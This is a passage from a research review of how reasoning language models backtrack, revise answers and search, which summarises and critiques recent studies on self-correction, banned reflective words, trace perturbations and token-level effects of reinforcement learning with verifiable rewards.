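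| Task | Accuracy of first attempt (%) | Wrong answers repaired (%) | Right answers broken (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 32.2 | 23.3 | 22.8 | +8.4 |
| Crosswords | 9.7 | 7.2 | 62.0 | +0.45 |

In mathematics, the model was as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one as to change a wrong answer to a right one. Its accuracy rose because it started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. A model with the same rates but an initial accuracy of 60 percent would have lost more than 4 percentage points.

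This is still better than random revision. At an accuracy of 32.2 percent, random revision that broke 22.8 percent of the right answers would repair about 11 percent of the wrong ones, while the model repaired 23 percent. But in crosswords, the model's revisions were close to random. Random revision that broke 62 percent of the right answers would repair 6.7 percent of the wrong ones, and the model repaired 7.2 percent.

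The mathematics result could mean that the model was more likely to doubt its wrong answers than its right ones. Or its second attempts may simply have been better, for example because it had more room to work. A second attempt with a neutral cue would help separate these explanations, but all the cues tested were requests to reconsider.

### First answers and final answers

Reasoning models often state an answer and then keep working. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much this later work adds. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks and had another model mark every line that gave a possible answer. They counted everything after the first such line as reflection.

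More than 90 percent of the reflections kept the same answer or replaced a right answer with an equivalent one. For most models, fewer than 2 percent changed a wrong answer to a right one. Final answers were about 1.5 to 3.5 points more accurate than first answers.

| Model | First answer right (%) | Final answer right (%) | Net share of wrong first answers repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1 | 90.6 | 14 |
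| Qwen3-8B | 81.2 | 84.7 | 19 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3 | 82.4 | 15 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3 | 65.1 | 7 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, puts the small gains in context. R1-0528, an updated version of R1, could have gained at most 11 points because its first answer was already right 89 percent of the time. For the same reason, a high rate of confirmation doesn't show that the model isn't really checking. A perfect checker would also confirm most of R1's answers, and would do so repeatedly if the model kept returning to them. R1 did keep returning to them on MATH-500, where it stated an answer about six times per trace.

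The gains are small enough for measurement errors to matter. Human annotators judged that 94 percent of the marked answers were extracted correctly, so the 6 percent error rate is larger than any of the gains. R1 gained 0.4 points on each of two AIME contests, where answers are whole numbers, but 4.2 points on OlympiadBench and 3.2 on MATH-500, where an answer can be a formula. Some of the "repairs" on those last two benchmarks may only have put a right answer into a form that the automatic check accepted.

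Kang and colleagues also intervened. They trained a small model to detect possible answers and stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as one appeared. The model used 30 percent fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.7 to 80.9 percent, which means it made about a quarter more errors. The largest loss, 5.8 points, was on AIME 2025, the hardest of the five benchmarks for this model. The detector may have stopped some traces at a line that was not really an answer. With that reservation, the experiment shows that later checks affect the result and use considerable computation.

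Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First answers became 7.7 points more accurate in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points more accurate in the 32-billion-parameter one, while the contribution of reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. This suggests that training mainly improved the models' first answers rather than their ability to correct them.

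But a model can do a great deal of checking before it states its first answer. Kang and colleagues count everything up to that point as part of the first answer, including any testing and correcting of intermediate results. R1 wrote about 7,200 tokens on average before its first answer and about 3,100 after it. The improvement in first answers could therefore come partly from better checking along the way.

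Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern with supervised fine-tuning. They took traces that stated the right answer more than six times and cut them off at different statements of it, from the first to the sixth. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each version, with the same total number of training tokens. With traces from Qwen3-8B, training on the longest versions gave 4 points more accuracy than training on the shortest, but only 0.3 points of that gain came from reflection. With traces from R1, the total gain was similar, but reflection contributed 1.15 points. Kang and colleagues suggest that several derivations of the same answer expose the model to more ways of solving a problem, which would make them useful even though none of them corrects anything.

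Training models on examples of successful correction brought no extra benefit. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned models on different sets of problems, in which the share of problems whose example trace corrected a wrong answer ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Accuracy changed by less than 2 points, with no consistent trend, and the models became no better at correcting their own answers.

Reinforcement learning can also have the opposite effect. Lin and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about videos in two stages, first from a preview and a few selected frames and then, if it chose, after retrieving more frames. With a reward for the final answer, revision went from costing 0.3 points to adding 0.5 on one benchmark, while the accuracy of first answers stayed at about 60 percent. They explain this by rewriting the formula. Final accuracy is

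ρ + (1 − ρ − δ)a

so if revision repairs 30 percent of errors and breaks 5 percent of right answers, ten more points of first-answer accuracy add only 6.5 points at the end. The better the model is at revising, the less the reward pushes it to be right at first. Their model could look at new evidence before revising, however, which a model working on a mathematics problem usually can't.

### Backtracking before and after training

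Counting corrections anywhere in the trace avoids the main weakness of Kang and colleagues' method. Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this for university-level physics problems in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1, so it already backtracked often. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning and fine-tuned another on a larger model's traces. Then they sampled 100 attempts at each of 80 problems and searched for phrases that clearly take something back, such as "Wait, no" or "I made a mistake".

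| Model | Backtracks per trace | In right attempts | In wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.2 | 12.9 | 31.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 23.9 | 20.6 | 27.7 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 14.4 | 10.4 | 19.9 |

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about 39 to 54 percent without making backtracking more frequent overall. It increased backtracking in correct attempts and reduced it in wrong ones. Woodward and colleagues conclude that the model now backtracks more on problems it can solve and gets stuck less often in useless loops of correction.

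Part of this shift would appear even if the model backtracked exactly as before. About 15 percent of attempts went from wrong to right, and those were probably on harder problems, where the model backtracks more. If they averaged 31.4 backtracks, as failed attempts did before training, the average for all right attempts would rise from 12.9 to about 18, which is roughly two thirds of the observed increase. This doesn't explain why backtracking dropped in wrong attempts, so some of the redistribution is probably real.

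The fine-tuned model backtracked much less and still reached 58 percent on these problems, so higher accuracy evidently does not require more backtracking. But on problems taken from textbooks, lecture notes and research papers, which differed more from the training data, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 4 to 6 points higher. It is unclear whether its backtracking helped there, because the two models differ in many other ways.

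### Banning the words

Researchers can also prevent a model from writing reflective words. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) listed 17 words, including "wait", "alternatively", "check" and "verify". Before the model chose each token, they lowered the scores of all tokens containing these words so much that it almost never chose them. The table shows accuracy in percent without and with the ban.

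| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 | 73.3 → 71.3 | 66.7 → 68.0 | 16–31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0 | 70.0 → 69.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 | 23–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 | 13–16% |

The traces became shorter, and accuracy hardly fell. Most of the differences in accuracy are too small to interpret. An AIME contest has 30 problems, so over five runs a difference of 2 percentage points is three answers out of 150. Some of the gains may also be a by-product of the shorter traces, because Wang and colleagues marked an answer wrong if the model had not finished after 32,768 tokens.

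These results fit the surface-text view of the words themselves, but they don't show that checking is useless, because the models kept checking. In one example, Qwen3-32B under the ban still discarded a false root and substituted its solution into both original equations. The ban removed the repeated announcements of another look, which had led the unrestricted model to derive essentially the same algebra five times.

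Wang and colleagues also tried a prompt that tells the model to skip its written reasoning, with a limit of 10,000 tokens. QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 73.3 to 46.7 percent. The model evidently needed much of its written reasoning, but not the words that made it sound reflective. Some checking may also go unwritten, since OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without writing out their steps when their base models predict text better.

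The ban hurt other models more. Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, which had learned to reason by imitating a larger model, lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues infer that models trained by imitation depend on the banned words in a way that models trained by reinforcement learning do not. Size could also explain the larger drops, since the models trained by imitation were all smaller than Qwen3-32B. The ban also hurt a vision model trained by reinforcement learning, whose score on a hard test of reasoning about images fell from 34.8 to 27.5 percent as its traces shrank by 60 percent.

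The list of banned words also includes "but", "now" and "any", so the ban affects much more than reflection. It may force a model into awkward sentences, which a small model may handle less well. Unchanged accuracy under the ban is therefore stronger evidence that reflective words don't matter than a drop in accuracy is that they do.

### Disturbing a trace that was going well

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested how nine reasoning models respond to changes in their reasoning traces. They took traces that had led to correct answers in mathematics, science and logic, cut them off at one of five points and changed the text there. The model that had written the trace then continued it eight times.

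Some of the changes were harmless, such as a correct step written by another model. Others added noise, such as random characters or a Wikipedia paragraph. Others were misleading, such as a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or the start of a trace on another subject. The models nearly always recovered, meaning that at least five of the eight continuations ended on the right answer. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. The two strongest stayed above 99 percent accuracy even after five successive wrong steps, with some of the models' own reasoning between the steps.

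A judge labelled whether each of the 20 sentences after the change expressed doubt. In undisturbed traces, 15.3 percent of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after noise and misleading text and least after a correct step, then returned to normal within about five sentences. After a Wikipedia passage on American history, one model wrote, "Wait, hold on, that's about slavery and the Civil War", and returned to its problem about a two-digit number.

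Whether these models express doubt therefore depends on the content of the trace, but they can also do so when there is no error. One model responded to a correct step with "Wait, actually, that's correct", so unfamiliar text was enough to prompt a check.

Paraphrasing was the only change that consistently lowered accuracy, even though it introduced no error. Von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the whole trace up to the cut, which kept the content but removed most of the hesitation, leaving doubt in only 6.8 percent of sentences. The reasoning models then continued in the same confident style, with doubt in 7.6 percent of their sentences. Seven of the nine also wrote shorter traces, in several cases by about 60 percent.

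von Recum and colleagues take this as evidence that expressing doubt helps models to recover. The paraphrase changed more than doubt, though. It also gave the model a style that may have signalled a short, finished solution, and a model that stops early loses calculations as well as checks. To test doubt more directly, they added "Wait" after each kind of change in the logic problems. At the earliest cut, this raised the rate of recovery by 3 points after a paraphrase, by 1 point after a wrong step or a false fact, and by 20.5 points after the start of an unrelated trace. The word seems to have helped most when the model needed to return to the question. After errors there was little left to gain, because the models recovered from nearly all of them anyway.

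The recovery rates probably overstate how well these models correct themselves in practice. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had solved, and they planted the errors. Tsui found that models without reasoning training catch planted errors more easily than natural ones.

Finding an error is a separate skill from recovering from it. Von Recum and colleagues measured the first skill by asking models to locate the first mistake in a given piece of reasoning. They compared two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The reasoning version found the mistake in 50.8 percent of word-sorting problems, and the version without long reasoning found it in 2.8 percent. In multistep arithmetic, the figures were 76.4 and 76.0 percent.

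## Is branching a search?

In a search, later attempts depend on what earlier ones ruled out, so someone who has failed twice has a better chance of solving the problem than someone just starting. A tree shape doesn't show that a model is searching in this sense, because any trace with several attempts can be drawn as a tree, with the question at the root and a branch for each attempt. The answers of three people who worked on the problem separately could be drawn the same way.

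### What independent attempts achieve

Suppose a model gets a problem right in 30 percent of attempts. If it makes three independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7 percent. That is more than twice the original rate, without any search. This baseline can be strong in practice. On three sets of programming problems, *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared one attempt with long reasoning to eight attempts without long reasoning, using visible tests to pick one of the eight. The two methods scored within 1.3 points of each other on every set.

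A search can do far better than this if each failure rules out more than one candidate. Suppose a problem has ten yes-or-no decisions, and only one of the 1,024 possible paths is right. Guessing at random takes 1,024 attempts on average, and never repeating a failed path halves that to about 512. A solver who can find the earliest wrong decision after each failure needs only six on average, because each correction eliminates every path that begins with the same mistake.

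Wolf, Wies and Shashua prove a general version of this in *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026). If a model can locate its earliest mistake reasonably often, the number of attempts it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps times the options per step, rather than exponentially. If it detects only mistakes in the second half of an n-step solution, its chance of getting the first step right can stay the same for 2^(n/2) attempts, which is 1,024 attempts for a 20-step solution.

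The proof assumes that a model never resumes from a point it has already rejected. Wolf and colleagues found that real models often do, and that the resulting loops account for many of their failures. They also took successful AIME traces from a small R1-distilled model, cut them at each self-correction, and measured how often the model reached the right answer from there. Most corrections changed its chances little, some lowered them, and a few raised them a lot. If these traces are typical, most visible corrections rule out very little.

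### Do later attempts use earlier failures?

One way to test whether branching is a search is to compare independent attempts with attempts that follow a known failure. *ReAPO* (2026) did this with a small Qwen model on AIME 2025, allowing a second attempt after an automatic check had rejected the first. With large budgets, these pairs matched the success rate of 2,048 independent attempts using about 1.7 times fewer answers. With very small budgets, independent attempts did slightly better. The failed attempt evidently helped, but an outside check had identified it as a failure, and a model normally has no such check inside a trace.

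Earlier attempts can also hinder later ones. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models reason much less when their prompt contains previous solutions, and sometimes copy one word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted the same program as its fifth, seventh and eighth solutions to one problem, despite repeated messages that its answer was wrong.

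Repetition happens within single traces too. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, gave models the 24 Game, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Given 12, 13, 2 and 8, Claude Sonnet 3.7 repeatedly tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which is 19. QwQ-32B repeated one loop 90 times until it ran out of tokens. These are early reasoning models, and the examples don't show how common such failures are.

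Lu and colleagues also use a formula to explain why a careless search can look competent on easy problems. A model that overlooks one of the two branches at a fork 10 percent of the time would have a 66 percent chance of finding a single solution five levels down, but only a 5 percent chance at 30 levels.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing dependence across whole traces in *ARBOR*. They studied Qwen3-8B on logic puzzles, the 24 Game and planning problems. A language model converted each step of a trace into a standard form, and a program worked out which earlier result the step built on. The program could also calculate whether a solution was still reachable from a branch.

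Some results look like search. Qwen returned far less often to branches it had wrongly rejected than to branches it had merely left. Both kinds could still have led to a solution, so the rejection itself seems to have influenced what the model did next. A keyword filter for words like "alternatively" flagged some steps as premature switches, but in about half of them the model left a branch that could not have led to a solution.

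Other results fit poorly with search. The model sometimes kept deriving results from a hypothesis it had rejected, usually a real dead end. When it rechecked something although nothing relevant had changed, it reversed its verdict less than 5 percent of the time. It caught fewer than a third of the steps that its earlier results did not permit. Qwen3-8B therefore appears to keep a partial and unreliable record of what it has ruled out. Li and colleagues did not test what the model would do with rejections removed from its traces, and they did not study a base model, so their results don't show whether reinforcement learning created this record-keeping.

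### Trees and graphs made from many answers

Saha and colleagues built their trees from about 20,000 correct answers to 235 AIME questions, written by four models including OpenAI's o3 and an updated R1. One model split the answers into steps. Another then merged steps with the same mathematical content, ignoring differences such as variable names. Two answers therefore share a path until they first differ in substance. The researchers checked 100 merging decisions and found five errors. The trees map the lines of reasoning available for each problem, but they don't record a search by any one model.

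Saha and colleagues used the trees to measure how RLVR changes the variety of a model's reasoning. From each of 200 points in the trees, they sampled 128 continuations from a distilled model (one fine-tuned on a stronger model's traces) and 128 from the same model after RLVR. The number of distinct continuations fell by about two on average in Qwen3-8B and by eight in Gemma 3 12B. The judge had already merged continuations that differed only in wording, so the loss was not only in style.

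Their maze experiments suggest that RLVR taught the distilled Qwen3-8B to avoid walls but made it less likely to try different routes. The model solved 7.6 percent of 500 mazes before RLVR and 13.0 percent after. When the researchers blocked all moves into walls, it solved 62.6 percent before RLVR and 39.2 percent after.

But a model's answers can vary less from one another while each still involves just as much search. A depth-first search program, which follows one branch to its end before going back to try the next, can write exactly the same trace every time, and it is still searching. The loss of variety mainly reduces what independent attempts can achieve.

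Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) found a similar narrowing in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, and they did include base models. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024, reinforcement learning reduced the average number of distinct wrong traces among 256 samples from 88 to 46, and the average number of distinct correct traces from 4.4 to 3.3. They counted whole traces as distinct if their wording differed enough, which is a cruder measure than Saha and colleagues' merging by content.

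They also graphed the reasoning by sorting the sentences from all the models' answers into 2,000 groups by similarity and linking two groups whenever a sentence from one followed a sentence from the other. Reinforcement learning concentrated visits and links in fewer groups, which served as hubs. These measures fell from the most important group to the least at about 2.5 times the previous rate. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's traces had the opposite effect, cutting the rate to about a third.

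Small loops in the graphs also became more common after both kinds of training, and *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* interprets them as signs of backtracking and verification. The loops are weak evidence for this, because a link shows only that one sentence came after another, not that it used the other's result. A model that repeats itself also produces loops. And because each graph combines 256 answers, the links in a loop may come from different answers, none of which returned to an earlier step.

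### Dead ends and distractors

To test backtracking more directly, Saha and colleagues placed models at about 2,500 dead ends in mazes, where the only useful move was to reverse the last one. RLVR raised the average probability of that move from 6.5 to 16.9 percent in SmolLM3-3B and from 0.7 to 15.4 percent in Qwen3-8B. These are large improvements, but both results are still below the 25 percent expected from picking one of the four directions at random. Even after RLVR, Qwen3-8B's recorded probability of reversing was zero at 1,824 of the dead ends.

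The models' earlier training may explain the low starting point. Before RLVR, they had learned to imitate 30,000 program-generated maze solutions, which presumably never entered a dead end. In Wei and Kim's theory of learned backtracking, imitating such solutions makes a model less likely to backtrack. RLVR may therefore have partly restored a habit that imitation had weakened.

For mathematics, Saha and colleagues inserted a distractor, a step from the solution to a different problem, into a partial solution. The table shows how often the model's answer stayed correct.

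| Model | How the two versions are related | Distilled (%) | Trained with RLVR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | RLVR followed distillation | 7.7 | 13.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | RLVR followed distillation | 9.0 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Each trained separately from the base model | 7.0 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Each trained separately from the base model | 52.7 | 81.8 |

The models trained with RLVR did better by 4 to 29 points. The two 32-billion-parameter versions come from separate training runs, so the 29-point difference doesn't measure what RLVR adds to a distilled model. Some of the difference may also come from being better at mathematics in general. Gemma's accuracy without a distractor was 23.6 percent before RLVR and 26.4 percent after it. If the table counts answers that were right both with and without the distractor, about 38 percent of Gemma's right answers stayed right when the distractor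 was added before RLVR, and about 50 percent did after it, which would still be a clear improvement.

However, recovering from a distractor doesn't require search. In the example that Saha and colleagues print, a model is adding a series of terms when an unrelated quadratic equation appears, and it continues with the next term. Ignoring the equation was correct, but the equation provided no information that could guide a later attempt.

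Neither recovery test includes the base model. If the base model recovered as often as the version trained with RLVR, the distilled model's lower score would be a side effect of distillation. If it recovered less often than both, the results would fit either new abilities or amplified habits. The comparison would be straightforward on the mathematics problems but hard on the mazes, because the researchers introduced new tokens for the moves, which a base model has not been trained on.

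### Written-out search against independent attempts

*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared small models trained to search with models that could only make separate attempts. The tests were four-number Countdown puzzles, each with 1,152 possible paths, and hard Sudoku puzzles. For each game, one model learned from complete records of depth-first searches, including dead ends, while the other learned from only the solutions in those records. The models had 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku, and had no other training.

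At test time, the first kind of model wrote one long search, and the second made many independent attempts. Both got credit if they found a solution anywhere. The researchers gave them equal amounts of computation, which matters because each new token takes more computation as a trace gets longer. Independent attempts did better on Countdown at every amount of computation tested, while the written-out search did better on Sudoku.

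Qin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to depth. A Sudoku solution requires dozens of compatible choices, so starting over discards many correct ones, while a Countdown solution has only three operations. Cai and colleagues likewise found that models needed more wrong turns in their training traces for Sudoku than for Countdown. The quality of the search used for training also mattered. The depth-first program solved only 57 percent of the Countdown puzzles, and the model that copied it made many of the same mistakes. Larger models did no better, because they copied the same flawed search. The model trained on solutions alone usually needed fewer than ten attempts on the puzzles it solved.

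Writing out every step also hurt the model's performance. When Qin and colleagues left one step out of each search record, so that the model had to work it out internally, its results were about as good as those from independent attempts.

They then trained both Countdown models with GRPO on puzzles the models had already seen. The searching model improved at every budget and solved nearly 70 percent of test puzzles at the longest trace length, more than the program it had learned from. It also explored in an order less like the program's. The other model solved about 42 percent in a single attempt, but further attempts helped it much less than they had before GRPO. Even before GRPO, it could solve all the puzzles in that 42 percent within 64 attempts.

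The searching model's result is some of the best evidence that reinforcement learning can improve a search and not just repeat it. But the model had learned to search from half a million examples, so the experiment can't show that a search would arise without them. Even after GRPO, its accuracy on Countdown was only comparable to what the other model achieved with independent attempts before GRPO, so search offered little advantage in this game.

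### What makes a model turn back?

In a search, a model turns back because an attempt has failed. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, found that the first word of a trace can determine whether a model backtracks at all. R1-distilled models produced long traces with checks and changes of approach when forced to begin with "Okay" or "Alright", but went straight to a solution when forced to begin with "To". The first word set the kind of trace before the model had made any attempt that could fail.

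When the models chose for themselves how to respond, they often chose badly. They tended to answer questions such as "What is 6 + 3 in base-7?" directly, although starting with "Okay" improved accuracy by up to 60 percent. On questions about capital cities, they tended to write long traces, although short ones worked better. The researchers note that these models were trained on a mix of direct solutions and R1 traces, with nothing to indicate when each was appropriate. A model trained by reinforcement learning alone might choose better. The result also concerns only the overall mode, so changes of approach within a trace that begins with "Okay" may still respond to real failures.

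Their experiment with simple graphs shows how a model can learn to choose a branch without searching. The model had to follow one of two paths from a starting point, with nothing at the fork to show which led to the target. It trained only on the successful path. It became very confident at the fork, about equally so whether it chose the right path or the wrong one. When the solutions ran backwards from the target, so that there was no fork, it solved nearly every problem.

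Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!*, made backtracking an explicit action. In their environment, Spatial-Gym, a model draws a path across a grid one move at a time and must satisfy rules such as separating stones of different colours. In one version, it can undo moves. They tested eight models on 500 puzzles. The option to undo lowered accuracy for the two strongest models, by 5.8 points for GPT-OSS 120B and 1.8 for OLMo 3.1 32B, but raised it by 1.1 to 2.7 points for several weaker models.

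With the undo action, GPT-OSS reached the exit in 94 percent of puzzles, up from 85 percent, but its share of correct solutions fell from 16.0 to 10.2 percent. Getting stuck is easy to notice, whereas a path that reaches the exit can still break a rule. Models used the action mostly to shorten their paths rather than to explore alternatives. Humans solved 98 percent of the puzzles.

The smaller loss, 1.8 points, is nine puzzles out of 500 and could easily be chance. The larger loss probably isn't chance, but GPT-OSS rarely used the undo action, so undoing moves may not have caused all of it. The models could also reason before every move, so they could have considered and rejected alternatives in their traces without undoing anything on the grid. Spatial-Gym therefore shows that the option to undo moves is not enough to produce a useful search, but it provides little evidence about the searches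 models may carry out in text.

### Do subgoals constrain later steps?

Decomposition can meet the same standard as search. A subgoal matters if later steps would be different without it. If a trace contains "First, find the area" but never uses the area, the subgoal is only a heading. In the invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5, the plan to add two counts does affect later steps, because its flaw leads to the wrong total of 53. Yuan and colleagues' nested functions also require real decomposition, whether or not the model writes down the inner function's result.

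There is very little direct evidence from ordinary traces on whether branching is a search. Counts of subgoals don't settle the question, and Gandhi and colleagues' primed Llama even set subgoals less often as it improved. Li and colleagues again come closest, because their program tracks whether a model completes the subgoals it sets. Traces in which Qwen3-8B dropped an achievable subgoal for good had 1.24 times the odds of ending in a wrong answer, compared with other traces of the same length on the same task. Traces that kept returning to a subgoal without making progress on it had 1.28 times the odds.

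If later steps had depended heavily on the dropped subgoals, the effect would probably have been larger. Many of these subgoals may have been little more than headings, or the model may have found another route that made them unnecessary. The measurements are also uncertain, since human reviewers confirmed only 32 percent of the steps that Li and colleagues' method flagged as abandoning a promising branch or subgoal. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would replace a subgoal in the middle of a trace with a different but equally reasonable one and see which of the two the model then pursues.

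## Changes in word choice and inside the model

RLVR affects a model's text only by changing the probabilities of the next token, however much it changes the parameters. Researchers can give a base model and its trained version the same unfinished answer and find the places where the two would continue differently. They can then generate an answer with one model, taking single tokens from the other at those places, to see how much of the gain in accuracy depends on them.

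Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, did this with Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with GRPO. On 120 problems from the AIME contests of 2022 to 2025, training raised pass@1 from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. The trained model's answers typically began with "Alright, I have this problem". They were twice as long as before training and used "wait" 5.7 times per answer, up from 0.3.

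### A few hundred borrowed tokens

Zhang and colleagues combined the two models into a hybrid. At every step, a program compares the two models' most probable next tokens given the text so far. If they match, the base model samples the next token as usual. If they differ, the program adds the trained model's token to the text instead.

The program borrowed a token at about 4 percent of positions, and the hybrid's pass@1 was 18.4 percent. The share of the gain it recovered is

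(18.44 − 10.00) / (19.32 − 10.00) = 90.5%

with a 95 percent confidence interval from 77 to 109. On MATH-500, hybrids made from three pairs of models, including a Llama pair, recovered between 87 and 107 percent.

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had found much the same with Qwen2.5-32B in *Sparse but Critical*, and they also ran the experiment in reverse. They swapped tokens wherever the two models' probabilities differed by more than a set threshold. For the trained model, they used Zeng and colleagues' GRPO version and a stronger one trained with DAPO. The table shows how many tokens per answer they had to change on AIME 2024 for one model to roughly match the other's accuracy.

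| Trained version | Trained model's tokens put into the base model's answers | Accuracy (%) | Base model's tokens put into the trained model's answers | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2 → over 25 | 29 (5%) | 25.5 → under 8.3 |
| DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2 → over 44 | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8 → under 8.5 |

Swapping in about 30 base-model tokens per answer was enough to remove the whole gain from GRPO, although most of those tokens looked reasonable in context. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps, so the gain doesn't depend on any single word.

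Meng and colleagues conclude, largely in line with the amplification view, that RLVR mostly reorders candidates the base model already had. Even where the base and trained models differed substantially, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's three most probable tokens in over 80 percent of cases for DAPO and over 90 percent for GRPO. They allow that the rare promotions of improbable tokens may matter too. Supervised fine-tuning changed the probabilities at far more positions than RLVR did.

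But a series of plausible choices can add up to a very improbable answer. A hybrid answer in Zhang and colleagues' experiment contains about 250 borrowed tokens. If the base model had a 30 percent chance of picking each one, its chance of picking them all would be 0.3²⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹³¹. The base model doesn't need all 250, since many are different wordings of the same thing, but nobody knows how many it does need. A tutor who could change 250 words while a student wrote out a solution could give a lot of help. The small share of borrowed tokens is therefore better evidence of where the two models differ than of whether the base model could have managed without them.

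### "Alright" and "wait"

All 1,920 hybrid answers to the AIME problems begin with "Alright". To test the effect of this word, Zhang and colleagues made the base model start with it and then write the rest on its own. They also inserted "Wait" by rule. The trained model often wrote "Wait" in place of a section heading, so one rule made the base model write "Wait" whenever it was about to start a heading right after a formula.

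| Model or change to the base model | pass@1 (%) | pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no change | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Starts with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| Starts with "Alright", then uses its own most probable token wherever the two models disagree | 14.7 | 36.7 |
| Uses the trained model's token wherever they disagree (the hybrid) | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| Forced "Wait" after formulas | 4.5 | 20.8 |
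| Trained model | 19.3 | 40.0 |

"Alright" alone recovered 35 percent of the gain. Nguyen and colleagues had found that the first word can determine which kind of trace a distilled model writes. The same may happen here, since the base model was presumably trained on many worked solutions that begin in this conversational way. But the 35 percent figure is uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues forced "Alright, I", which is even closer to the trained model's usual opening, pass@1 was only 11.6 percent. The base model's score also varied between about 8.2 and 10.3 percent from run to run.

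The evidence that the later tokens contribute is stronger. They add 5.2 points beyond "Alright" alone (confidence interval 3.1 to 7.6). The base model gained only 1.5 points from its own most probable tokens at the same positions, so replacing a randomly drawn token with the most probable one can account for only 1.5 of the 5.2 points. The rest depends on the trained model's choices.

Forcing "Wait" cut accuracy by more than half. A second rule inserted the word whenever it was among the base model's five most probable tokens. Accuracy under this rule was 6.3 percent, and all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. The trained model uses "Wait" about as often as this rule inserted it. When Zhang and colleagues forced "Wait" after an "Alright" opening, accuracy fell to 0.26 percent.

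These results seem to contradict *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, in which "Wait," helped base models recover from faulty reasoning. In that experiment, however, the word always came after a mistake. Zhang and colleagues' rules depend on formatting or on the word's probability, so they can interrupt a correct calculation, which the model may well then abandon. The word can evidently change what a base model does, but whether the change helps depends on where the word occurs.

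Zhang and colleagues looked at 19 problems that the base model failed in all 16 attempts but the hybrid solved at least once. The hybrid's 38 successful answers contain 9,099 tokens borrowed from the trained model that changed the text. Of these, 74.7 percent are ordinary content words, which mostly change the wording. Another 11.8 percent are formatting of formulas, and 2.2 percent are numbers. Only 2.6 percent are openings and reflective words, including the prefix "Re" (as in "Re-check").

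The 2.6 percent is a count of reflective words and doesn't measure their share of the benefit, because some words matter more than others. The category that covers "Alright" and pauses such as "Wait" has 190 entries, or five per answer. One of the five is the opening, so each answer has about four pauses. Four well-placed pauses could easily matter more than 180 changes of wording. In one successful answer, the base model had just added 404 and 405 to get 809 when the trained model inserted "Wait", and the text continued, "but we need to ensure that we are not double-counting." The base model wrote most of what follows such a word, so it can carry out at least some checks once something starts them.

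Zhang and colleagues describe, but did not run, an experiment that would measure the effect of these pauses. It would keep only the reflective replacements, at the positions the trained model picks, and compare the results with those from a rule that inserts such words equally often.

The hybrid also solved more problems than either model when given many attempts. At k = 256 it solved 67.5 percent of them (81 problems), compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model and 61.6 percent for the base model (about 74 each). Choosing one of the two models at random to write each whole answer, in proportions that matched the hybrid's pass@1, solved only 61.5 percent. The trained model's choices therefore help on some problems that it rarely solves by itself, and accuracy can improve without the loss of coverage that Yue and colleagues found at large k.

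This is still weak evidence of new abilities. The lead over the base model could be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7 points. The hybrid's answers also vary more than the trained model's, with 8.8 different final answers in 16 attempts versus 8.0, so it has more chances to reach the correct one by luck. Each hybrid attempt also requires running both models at every step.

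### Sampling the base model differently

The simplest form of the amplification view holds that RLVR only sharpens the base model, making its favoured answers even more probable. If so, a better way of sampling from the base model should achieve the same result without training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, using a method called power sampling.

If p(x) is the probability that the base model gives to a whole answer x, power sampling draws answers with probability proportional to

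p(x)^α

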